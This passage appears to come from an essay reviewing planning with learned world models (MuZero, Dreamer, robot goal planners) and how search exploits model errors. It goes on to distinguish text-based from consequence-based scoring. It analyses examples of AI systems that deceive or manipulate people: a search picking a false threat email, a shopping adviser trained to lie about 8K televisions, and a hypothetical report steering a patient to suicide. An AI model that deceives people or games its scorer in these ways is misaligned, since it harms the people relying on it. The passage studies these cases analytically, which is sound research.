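AlphaZero searches in much the same way, but its programmers supply the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaZero uses these rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Its estimate of who is winning may be wrong, but the positions it works out are always correct. MuZero checks for legal moves only at the root of its search tree, and its search can continue past the end of a game.

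AlphaZero also shows how much a good policy and value estimate can reduce the amount of search a planner needs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero still won their match, so the number of positions searched per second is a poor guide to a planner's strength.

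During training, Dreamer generates rollouts in its learned world model and adjusts a policy to earn more predicted reward. At run time, the policy chooses actions without searching over the model's predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. The task takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that a later version, Dreamer 4, learned to do it entirely from recorded gameplay.

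Dreamer does no search at run time, but training has selected its behaviour based on predicted consequences, much as a planner selects an action. A measure of run-time search doesn't capture this selection during training.

### Planning toward an image or an instruction

Games keep score, but a robot tidying a table has no points to maximise. Many recent planners use a picture of the desired result instead. A network called an encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers, and the world model predicts how those numbers will change. The planner then looks for actions whose predicted final state is closest to the encoded goal image:

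$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2.$$

The encoder can learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than robot data. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that first learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. The model then planned pick-and-place movements for robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data.

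However, an image is a poor guide to a distant goal. To put a cup in a bowl, the arm first has to reach for the cup, which can make the scene look less like the goal image. A planner with a short horizon avoids that step and gets stuck. In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) measured this effect on a real robot arm in 80 trials of four pick-and-place tasks, using a horizon of two actions.

| Method | Success |
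|---|---|
| Planning directly toward a photograph of the result | 0% |
| Policy alone, without planning | 13.8% |
| Planning toward intermediate images | 55.0% |
| Planning toward intermediate images, starting from the policy's proposal | 68.8% |

A video model generated the intermediate images from a written instruction. All three planning methods used the same horizon and world model, so most of the gain came from giving the search a better target.

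Other planners score predicted outcomes directly against a language instruction. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing network that matches videos to written descriptions. Its model predicts an encoding of the video that would follow a candidate movement, and the score measures how well that encoding matches an instruction such as "pick up the object that can eat".

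The main test used 288 simulated tasks with instructions, images and cube colours that the system had not seen in training. The planner succeeded on 87% of them. Ten robot policies trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22%, down from 90% on the training tasks. The policies could still carry out the movements but often chose the wrong cube or destination.

The 87% was easier to reach because the planner only had to choose among 12 movements retrieved from the demonstrations, and one of the demonstrated movements would solve each test task. The result therefore shows that the planner can choose the right known movement for a new instruction, but it is little evidence that the planner can invent movements. Prediction clearly mattered, because scoring the predictor's input directly gave only 9% success. Replacing the prediction with the true future gave 93%, so the planner would still make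 some wrong choices even with perfect prediction.

Li and colleagues also tested the system on tasks where precise contact mattered. When the planner used the cross-entropy method to find its own pushing movements, it moved the named cube at least 3 centimetres in 153 of 300 trials and never moved another cube. In pick-and-place trials on a real arm, where other software proposed feasible grasps and placements, it succeeded in 55 of 60. A rival system that used a large commercial model to interpret the instructions succeeded in 52.

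*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAGO, a planner that turns an instruction into a series of predicted intermediate states and updates them at every step. In a grid world where the route to the goal often curves around obstacles and stepping into water ends the attempt, LAGO succeeded 84% of the time at a medium distance from the goal, compared with 30% for a policy that imitated demonstrations. But when a robot arm had to move a cube, the imitation policy did better at the longest distance, succeeding 40% of the time compared with 11% for LAGO. Barbeau and colleagues suspect that their world model predicts grasping poorly.

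More search does not reliably close such gaps. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze by adjusting each candidate plan up to 90 times. The first 10 adjustments brought the robot closer to its intermediate targets. After that, the predicted error kept falling, but the real error did not.

The new planner replaces most of the original planner's adjustments with a network that proposes sensible plans, and uses the same world model to choose among them. Carrying out a single proposal succeeded in 44.7% of trials, and choosing among a pool of proposals succeeded in 78.7%. With a smaller pool and five adjustments per plan, the new planner succeeded in 89.1% of trials, compared with 67.6% for the original, and used 26 times less computation. On a task that required pushing a T-shaped block into position, it succeeded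 in at most 57% of trials.

### When every plan looks the same

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, found a more basic failure. The world model LeWM solves 98% of trials on a standard version of the T-block task. They built a simulated task with several small objects, in which a small disc has to reach a coloured zone or push the right object into one. LeWM succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. The task was feasible, since a hand-written program with access to the true positions solved 82% of trials.

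The cause was the encoder. In the new scenes, random actions changed only 0.37% of the image at each step, compared with 0.64% in the T-block task, because the disc rarely hit anything. An encoder could therefore ignore the disc and the objects and still predict almost as accurately in training. Strohm and colleagues could not recover the position of either from the encoder's output. The model predicted almost the same future for every action, so the planner had little basis for choosing between them. Sampling more action sequences would only add candidates with nearly equal scores.

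The repair was an extra training objective in which a small network had to infer the action taken between two consecutive encoded images, so the encoder had to retain information about the disc's movement. Overall success rose from 0.3% to 35%, but most of that came from trials in which the disc only had to reach a zone, where it succeeded 99% of the time. On the pushing tasks, success was 24% at the easiest level, 16% at the middle level and zero at the hardest. Moving in one well-chosen fixed direction already succeeded 20% of the time at the easiest level but never at the middle level, so the 16% is better evidence than the 24% that the repaired planner can push an object toward a goal.

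## What a learned world model predicts and how planners exploit its errors

A world model keeps only the information that its training makes useful, as LeWM's lost disc showed. A "predicted state" can therefore be anything from a full picture of a room to a few numbers about future reward.

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, orders world models by how much of the observation they keep. Models that reconstruct images pixel by pixel keep the most. V-JEPA 2 keeps less, because it predicts the features that an encoder extracts from video. MuZero is near the low end, because it predicts only quantities that bear on reward. Kim argues that keeping more detail does not necessarily make a model better for control. For example, a video model of a street might render every tree correctly but get the traffic light wrong, since the light covers only a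 few pixels.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's model to match, over five predicted steps, the reward the agent received, the value of its situation, and the policy the search recommended. The model's internal rules don't otherwise need to match those of the real environment.

### Value equivalence

The formal version of this idea is value equivalence. Write $v_\pi(s)$ for the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ in the real environment, and $\tilde{v}_\pi(s)$ for the total that the model predicts. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model properly value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

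$$\tilde{v}_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every state } s.$$

The condition does not specify what the states look like or how they change. To illustrate what this permits, suppose a cart earns 4 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point per minute. The short corridor takes one minute and the long one takes two. Both corridors are empty in warehouse A, but in warehouse B a glass vase stands in the short corridor, and the cart knocks it over without slowing down.

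| Route | Warehouse A | Warehouse B | Reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | Parcel delivered | Parcel delivered, vase broken | 3 |
| Long corridor | Parcel delivered | Parcel delivered, vase intact | 2 |

A value-equivalent model may map the camera images from both warehouses to the same hidden state. Its predictions of 3 and 2 are exactly right in both, so the planner takes the short corridor, and no rollout contains a vase. If broken glass later punctured the cart's tyres, the two warehouses would lead to different rewards and the model would have to distinguish them. The model must therefore cover any side effect that changes later reward, but it can leave out other side effects. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that a model can give features that never affect value, such as the background of an image, any behaviour without making the plans worse.

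They also prove that if the condition holds for every deterministic policy, the best policy according to the model is also the best in the real environment. The guarantee fails if the condition leaves out even one policy, because it may be the only best policy. This is a serious problem in practice because a model learns from the behaviour of earlier policies, and the best policy is usually one nobody has run yet.

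*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a further difficulty, caused by randomness. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A model that samples with those exact odds will often draw 10 when the true value is 0, and its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts 6 is wrong even on average, but its error is only 26. Training like MuZero's would therefore favour the wrong model over the exact one. Voelcker and colleagues correct the training by drawing several predictions and subtracting an estimate of their spread. They also show that a deterministic model can be enough to predict average values one step ahead, which supports MuZero's design.

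### How good MuZero's model is

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the discounted reward that a given sequence of actions earned with the reward the model predicted for it.

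The first and easiest test was whether the model could evaluate the agent's own current policy. Its predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The agents had trained on these same horizons, so the model was not value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

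He and colleagues then listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's reward predictions were less accurate for less likely sequences. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If a model does not predict higher reward for a better policy, searching more deeply with that model will not help find the policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

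In the most telling experiment, He and colleagues removed MuZero's learned policy from the search and gave every move the same probability, so that the search no longer favoured the policy's preferred moves. They also replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random rollouts in the model, to make sure that any success came from the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent, but far worse than the same search with the true rules of the game. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

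With the policy again guiding it, enough search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than it would have with the true rules. In Breakout, search never beat the policy. The policy helps partly by reducing the time spent on bad moves, and He and colleagues found that it also keeps the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, the sequences explored with the policy's guidance had smaller prediction errors than those explored without it.

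The tests used three fairly simple games without randomness, and He and colleagues warn against extending the result to systems that add other training objectives. Still, MuZero's planner worked only close to the agent's existing behavior in these tests, which makes MuZero's success weaker evidence that the planner can find good actions throughout a simulated world.

### Most of the benefit comes during training

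Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, had already studied where MuZero benefits from search. They tested variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Ms. Pac-Man and simulated robots. They scored the variants on a scale where 0% is a random policy and 100% is the full system.

| Where the system used full search | Median score |
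|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Run-time search was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, but it added little in most tasks. Searching much more did not help either, and with 625 simulations per move the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual setting. By the end of training, the policy had already learned most of what search could add.

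Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no errors about what happens next. Scores typically rose by about 2 points, although Ms. Pac-Man scores more than doubled. When they then switched to a breadth-first search, which tries every action without regard to the policy, scores fell sharply even with the simulator, because the learned value estimate was unreliable for situations that the policy rarely reaches. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest estimated value was substantially worse than following the policy.

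Training MuZero to predict only rewards, values and moves does not seem to explain these problems. When Hamrick and colleagues trained a version that also had to reconstruct its observations, the model became slightly more accurate, but the pattern of results stayed the same.

### Why a search finds the optimistic errors

Planning has the same winner's curse as search over texts, but the error can be in the predicted future as well as in the scorer. A planner is more likely to choose a plan when an error makes it look better than it is, and usually rejects a plan that an error makes look worse.

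If every plan is truly worth 50 points and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the highest predicted score among 10 plans averages about 65. That average rises to about 75 for 100 plans and 82 for 1,000, but the chosen plan is still worth 50.

Planners that refine their plans over several rounds exploit model errors even more. If the cross-entropy method selects plans in one round because of a prediction error, it samples more densely around them in the next. Errors also tend to be largest in states that were rare in the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that an optimised plan need not resemble the behaviour in that data. The plan can therefore lead the model into those rare states, where errors compound because each prediction builds on the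 last.

### Fireballs that never came

The best-known early case is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). In their version of the video game Doom, monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on recorded play, then trained a small policy entirely inside the model. A temperature setting controlled how random the model's predictions were.

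| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two policies that had looked almost perfect did no better than chance. In early experiments, one policy learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing and put out any fireball that began to form. These movements had no such effect in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

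However, the top row of the table doesn't clearly show exploitation. In a longer version of their paper, Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the policy did. With nothing to dodge, the policy had nothing to learn. The extinguished fireballs are better evidence because the policy's own movements caused that error. Adding randomness made such tricks unreliable, but too much made the game inside the model too hard to learn from.

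This was also a failure of training. The finished policy mapped its inputs straight to a movement and compared no plans while playing.

### The same failure at run time

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effects of searching at run time. Most tests of planners report only whether the robot eventually succeeded, so they don't show what a single search does. Tian and colleagues instead carried out the planner's current best plan in a simulator after every round of the search.

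In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. The planner used a published world model, DINO-WM, and the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates per round. Its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 rounds (the standard setting), and 28% after 60 rounds, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. In a typical failure, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

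As the plans went from good to bad, the predicted differences between candidates became less reliable. At round 10, about 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their results in the simulator. By round 20, only 44% did. The search had eliminated most of the real differences between candidates and was selecting largely on the model's mistakes.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. These seven included three world models and both the cross-entropy method and MPPI as planners. In the other six, this failure rate was at most 8%, and in two it was zero. Since the failure is common but not universal, a developer has to test for it.

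The model's predictions were almost no help in identifying plans that would fail. On Wall, both the predicted cost and the distance between the predicted final state and the training data separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance. This makes sense, since the search had selected every plan, failing or successful, for a predicted final state that looked like the goal.

The cause on Wall was a mismatch in the training data, where the stored positions recorded only half the distance that the agent moved in the images. The model learned both the positions and the images and passed its usual accuracy checks, but it underestimated how far each action moved the agent's position. The search then found plans with oversized actions that exploited the discrepancy.

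### Remedies

Tian and colleagues compared several repairs on Wall, each without replanning.

| Change to the planner or model | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stopping the search early | 56% |
| Penalty where five models disagree | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

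The round-trip check, their own method, uses a small network to estimate how much movement would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the plan calls for 12 units of movement but the network estimates 6, the plan receives a penalty. Each prediction covers a block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place, so the network estimates only the sum of the actions.

The check can use information that the predicted goal distance lacks, because it compares the predicted journey with the planned actions. But it lowered success from 67% to 52% on one task where the planner had been working well. Replanning also provides some of the same benefit. When the agent could make a second plan on Wall, and each search stopped after 10 rounds, the ordinary planner reached 88% and the check added just one percentage point. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the check still raised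 success from 70% to 81% with replanning.

Other remedies change the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* runs the planner, corrects the trajectories it produces, and trains the model further on them, so that the model learns about the states the planner tends to reach. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare the action taken with alternatives, which brought the planning cost closer to what the actions achieved.

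Some planning failures look like model errors but come from the score used to rank plans, so better predictions would not fix them. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner the real simulator in place of its learned model on 16 robot-arm tasks. Using five-step rollouts, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away but only 41% of the time when the target was twenty steps away, almost the same as the 40% it achieved with the learned model. The planner chose whichever plan ended nearest the target, but distance to the target is a poor measure of progress five steps into a twenty-step task. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar case, in which planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of the three versions of the model compared, the one with the least accurate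 one-step predictions was the best planner over long distances.

Alrasheed and colleagues also found that a small search worked well. They had a trained robot policy propose eight actions and used the world model to choose among them. Success rose from 65% to 77%. When a search is this small and stays this close to the policy's normal behaviour, there are few chances for the model's mistakes to affect the choice, which fits what He and colleagues saw in MuZero.

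### The model's verdict and the world

A planner can evaluate plans only by its model's predictions, so it searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome. It controls the real outcome only to the extent that those predictions are accurate. On Wall, searching for longer gave the planner more control over the predicted position but less over the real one.

Errors in a poor model limit what a planner can do, which provides some safety. As with over-optimised text, the result is usually an accident, such as a dropped cube, rather than events steered toward a particular outcome. This protection disappears as models improve. Correcting one error in the position data doubled the planner's success rate without changing the search or the goal.

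Making a model more accurate also doesn't add the outcomes it leaves out. The cart's model predicts its rewards perfectly, but the cart still breaks the vase. In the supplier example, a planner whose model overestimates how well threats work would select threatening emails that don't get the parts delivered. With a more accurate model, it would select whichever email does get them delivered, but if the model predicts only the delivery date, the supplier's trust will have no effect on the choice.

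## Scoring an output by its features and scoring it by its consequences

The two kinds of search differ in how they compute the score. An email can be scored as a text or by the consequences of sending it. Both searches in the supplier example compared the same three drafts, so the candidates alone do not reveal which kind of search took place. Similarly, a robot's motor command is a list of numbers, and one scorer could grade how smooth the list is while another grades where the arm would end up.

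### Two formulas

Let $x$ be everything the system knows when it scores a candidate, such as the manager's request, the contract and the supplier's record. A scorer that grades the text has the form

$$S_{\text{text}}(c) = g(x, c),$$

where $g$ checks the candidate against the request or some other standard. A consequence-based score has the form

$$S_{\text{cons}}(c) = \sum_s P(s \mid x, \text{emit } c)\, U(s).$$

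$P$ is the world model's probability that the world will end up in state $s$ if the system emits $c$ (or carries it out, if $c$ is a movement). $U$ is the value the scorer assigns to that state.

For the writing-quality scorer, $g$ is the grade out of 10. For the delivery scorer, $U$ is 1 if the parts are in the warehouse on Friday and 0 otherwise, so the false threat scores $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$.

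Keeping the drafts the same and changing only what would happen after the system sends one shows how the two scorers differ. Suppose the system knows that the supplier's mail server is down until Monday. No email can now affect Friday's delivery, so the delivery scorer gives all three drafts the same number, perhaps 0.3. The writing grades stay at 9.2, 8.5 and 6.8.

A score counts as consequence-based only if it depends on a prediction about something beyond the candidate itself. We need this test because the two formulas overlap. A state of the world includes the fact that a certain email was sent, so if $U$ measures only the writing quality of that email, the second formula gives the same numbers as the first. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made a similar point about Google Maps, which has no utility function of its own, although one could be fitted to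 its behaviour, as to any behaviour.

The condition "emit $c$" matters too. A grader that checks the date in the firm email against the contract uses a fact about the world, but it still fits the first formula because the contract has the same date whether or not the email goes out.

A score can also combine both kinds of term, and whether a penalty applies to a feature or a consequence can change which output wins. Suppose the manager has seen the false threat win and decides to subtract 0.4 whenever the supplier discovers the lie. If the world model predicts a 60% chance of discovery, the threat's score falls to $0.80 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.56$, and the firm email wins with 0.65. If the chance is only 10%, the threat scores 0.76 and wins again, so the search can still select lies that are unlikely to be discovered. Subtracting 0.4 for any false statement in the text instead lowers the threat's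 score to 0.40 whatever the chance of discovery, so the firm email wins, as long as the scorer can recognise the statement as false.

### One beam search that imitates or plans

Janner, Li and Levine provide an unusually clean comparison in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021). They trained a small network, the Trajectory Transformer, on recordings of simulated robots. They split each recording, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, into tokens, as developers do with text for a language model. The network learned to predict the next token, and a beam search then built likely continuations from the robot's current state.

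With the search ranking continuations by likelihood, the robot imitates the recordings. It carries out the first action of the most likely continuation and then searches again, as in model-predictive control. To make the robot plan, Janner and colleagues changed the ranking:

$$\text{imitation: } \log P(\tau \mid x), \qquad \text{planning: } \sum_t \hat{r}_t + \hat{R}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a predicted sequence of states, actions and rewards. The planning score is the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat{r}_t$ and $\hat{R}$, a prediction of the reward still to come.

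The two rankings can disagree even when they use the same predictions. Suppose the warehouse with the vase has recordings of human drivers, 80% of whom took the long corridor to avoid the vase. Ranking by likelihood puts the long corridor first, while ranking by predicted reward puts the short one first because it earns 3 points instead of 2. A cart that follows the reward ranking breaks the vase. Imitation preserves the drivers' care for the vase even though the score has no term for it, but it would also preserve their bad habits.

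When trained on expert recordings, the imitating search did as well as the experts, with scores of 104% and 109% on two simulated robots. Janner and colleagues tested the planning version on nine sets of recordings, many of mediocre performance. It averaged 78.9, against 47.7 for a policy trained purely to imitate. The gap was much wider for a hopping robot whose recordings came from a policy that was still learning. Planning scored 91.5 there, and imitation scored 27.6. Because the imitator in these nine tests was a separate network, they don't isolate the effect of changing the ranking, but they do show how much a search for reward can depart from its training data.

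The planning version still uses likelihood to propose each next step, but it uses predicted reward to choose among the proposals. Janner and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps the search away from actions absent from the network's training data, where a planner could exploit the model's errors.

A search is planning only if its ranking treats some predicted states as better than others. A world model and rollouts aren't enough, because the imitating version also predicts future states.

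### Asking for an outcome without scoring it

Janner and colleagues also tried something in between. They placed a desired final state at the start of the sequence and had the search find the most likely path given that ending. This got a simulated agent to chosen places in a four-room maze without any reward. By the rules of probability,

$$P(a \mid x, \text{goal}) = \frac{P(a \mid x)\, P(\text{goal} \mid x, a)}{P(\text{goal} \mid x)}.$$

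The probability of an action given the goal is proportional to how common the action is in the recordings multiplied by how often the goal follows it. The first factor favors imitating the recordings, and the second scores the action by its consequences.

A search for the most likely action given a good outcome can pick a common action over one that works better. Suppose that in 100 recordings, 90 drivers took the main aisle and 18 of them reached the loading dock on time. The other 10 took the side aisle, and 8 of them were on time. The side aisle works 80% of the time and the main aisle 20%. But 18 of the 26 drivers who arrived on time had taken the main aisle, so the search picks the main aisle.

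A commenter on Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in decision transformers, which generate actions by conditioning on a good result. These models do not reliably pick the action most likely to lead to that result, and their choices can reflect correlation rather than causation. They still perform reasonably well with little computation. So a system can steer toward an outcome, somewhat clumsily, without a utility function or a reward at run time.

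### Proofs, chess moves, approval and sales

A proof checker fits the first formula because it would return the same result even if publishing the proof helped thieves break into banks.

Test suites are harder to classify, because they run the candidate program and check what happens. The score depends on the program's consequences, but these occur in an isolated part of one computer, a world that may consist of a few variables in memory. So the scope of the world matters as well as the type of score.

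Suppose next that a chess program tries each legal move once, gives the resulting position to a value network, and plays the move with the highest value. The program never considers the opponent's reply. Yet the value is an estimate of who will win, because the network learned from the results of finished games. In the notation of the second formula,

$$V(s') \approx \sum_z P(z \mid s')\, z,$$

where $s'$ is the position after the move and $z$ is the result of the game, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Training has already estimated the sum over possible futures, and the network returns the answer without working through any of them.

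We can apply the mail-server test by changing the rules of chess so that a pawn reaching the last rank can become only a knight. A program that looks ahead with the new rules would take the change into account at once. The value network would keep returning its old estimates, which reflect consequences under the old rules, until somebody retrained it.

Developers score chat answers with preference models, which predict how a person will react to an answer. That reaction is one of the answer's effects, even though the models look like text graders because they receive only a prompt and an answer. The reaction also contains the person's own forecast, since a customer who is pleased with advice about a television is usually pleased because they expect to like the television.

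Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, analyse what happens when the answer can influence that forecast. Simplifying their notation, let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and let $E(s, z)$ be how well things turn out for the customer if the true state of the world is $s$. They compare

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, E(s, z), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\, E(s, z).$$

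In the foresight value, $b$ is what the customer believes about the world after the conversation. In the hindsight value, $P$ comes from a world model that has not been given the conversation. A misleading answer can raise the foresight value by changing the customer's beliefs. It cannot change $P$, so it affects the hindsight value only through what the customer then does.

Liang and colleagues tested this by training small language models as shopping advisers. The adviser could see the features of three products, which were hidden from the customer. Buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the lowest suitable price. A larger language model simulated the customers and rated the advice.

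When customers rated the adviser straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. One adviser falsely stated that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When customers saw a simulated result of their purchase before rating, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the adviser correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K. Liang and colleagues also report better results with hindsight in a study with human participants.

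Here the score that depended more on consequences produced the more honest adviser. This is because the customer who heard the lie was also the person whose outcome counted, so a lie that led to a bad purchase lowered the score. In the supplier example, the supplier hears the lie but the manufacturer's outcome counts. Whether scoring by consequences encourages deception therefore depends on whose outcomes $U$ includes.

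A scorer trained on sales learns from consequences further removed from the text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe a very similar scorer, built at Meta, that was trained on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. They collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their wording and trained the scorer to predict which version more viewers had clicked on. The scorer takes in text and returns a number, without modeling how a viewer notices the ad, hesitates and clicks.

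Jiang and colleagues then trained a language model to write ads that scored well, and compared it with a model trained to imitate well-written ads. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, the new model raised the share of viewers who clicked by 6.7%. They used the scorer in training instead of run-time search, but it could also rank a hundred drafts in a best-of-n search. That search would follow the same procedure as one that grades writing quality, but it would select text for its effect on people.

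The supplier's customer could do the same with an archive of old emails, each labelled with whether the goods arrived on time. If threats had usually worked, the scorer would score the false threat highly without predicting anything that would happen at the supplier's office. But the scores could be wrong, because firms probably threaten suppliers that are already very late, so threats might appear useless even if they help. Jiang and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing ads with the same image, title and intended audience.

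| Scorer | Estimates an effect of the output? | Predicts events when scoring? | Part of the world covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | No | No | None |
| Chess value network | Yes | Only the position after one move | One game |
| Preference model | Yes | No | One reader's reaction |
| Ad scorer trained on clicks | Yes | No | Whether viewers click |
| Delivery planner | Yes | Yes | The supplier, until Friday |

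The difference between the two formulas is therefore a matter of degree. A score can depend on consequences through a simulation or through training on past outcomes, and it can cover a narrow or wide range of effects. A simulation can use new facts immediately and evaluate a tactic that nobody has tried. A trained scorer mostly gives high scores to outputs that resemble past successes, although it may generalise to new cases. Because a trained scorer doesn't need a separate world model, looking for one won't reveal that its scores depend on consequences.

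It may also be hard to tell which kind a large network is. A language model acting as a judge could make some predictions internally, even if its instructions ask only for a grade. A developer could tell the judge that the supplier's mail server is down and see whether the judge ranks the emails differently. If it does, its grades depend at least partly on what the emails would achieve.

### Karnofsky's tool and the disease report

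The 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn contains an early design that fits the second formula. Karnofsky wrote out the "tool" as a short program. It turns the user's request into a utility function $U$ and goes through every possible action $a$. For each one it predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data $D$, and it keeps the best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(f(a, D)).$$

The last line reports $a^*$ to the user and displays its likely consequences. The function $f$ is a world model, so the procedure is world-state planning up to that line. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, gives the example of an AI that has to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases. A person who sees the plans can reject the first only if the report makes clear what each plan involves.

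Tallinn asked what would happen if someone gave such a system an extremely hard question, and what would guarantee that answering it had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky later asked which part of the program Tallinn would worry about, and Tallinn named the prediction function. In 2012, Karnofsky answered a version of the worry about side effects by arguing that the tool treats its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more if that would help. He also argued that there is no reason to expect the report to deceive anyone, because the reporting step contains no instruction to maximise anything.

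Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising, disputed this in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He first objected that no program could go through every possible action. A real planner needs shortcuts, as route-finding software does, and the plan it finds will depend on those shortcuts as well as on $U$.

The more important objection is that the system may also have to use search to choose the report that explains its plan. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user wants to know why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a cure for cancer, people may have no way to check the prediction. The designers would then want the system to choose plans and explanations that people can understand. To do so, it would have to predict how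 a person will react to each explanation and use those predictions to choose which one to report.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that the patient will soon die and that nothing can prevent it, because it predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. The report would then come true, so scoring it for accuracy would not rule it out.

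The supplier example has the same structure. Suppose the manager asks for a forecast of whether the parts will arrive by Friday. If the manager reads no forecast, the parts have a 65% chance of arriving by then. If the forecast is "yes", the manager waits, and the chance stays at 65%. If it is "no", the manager cancels the order, and the chance drops to zero.

| Forecast | Chance it is true if nobody reads it | Chance it is true if the manager reads it |
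|---|---|---|
| The parts will arrive | 65% | 65% |
| The parts will not arrive | 35% | 100% |

Scoring by the middle column gives "yes" the higher score, while scoring by the last column favors "no" because reading the forecast makes it true. Both methods reward accuracy, but only the second includes the effect of issuing the forecast. Consequence-invariant training is meant to produce predictors of the first kind.

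In a comment under the reply, Karnofsky proposed that a fixed procedure, rather than the search, produce the report. It would print the plan and answer questions about its effects without using a utility function to choose the words. Yudkowsky replied that this might be possible but would be hard, because a system that represents the world in an unfamiliar way could not easily explain itself without reasoning about what people would understand.

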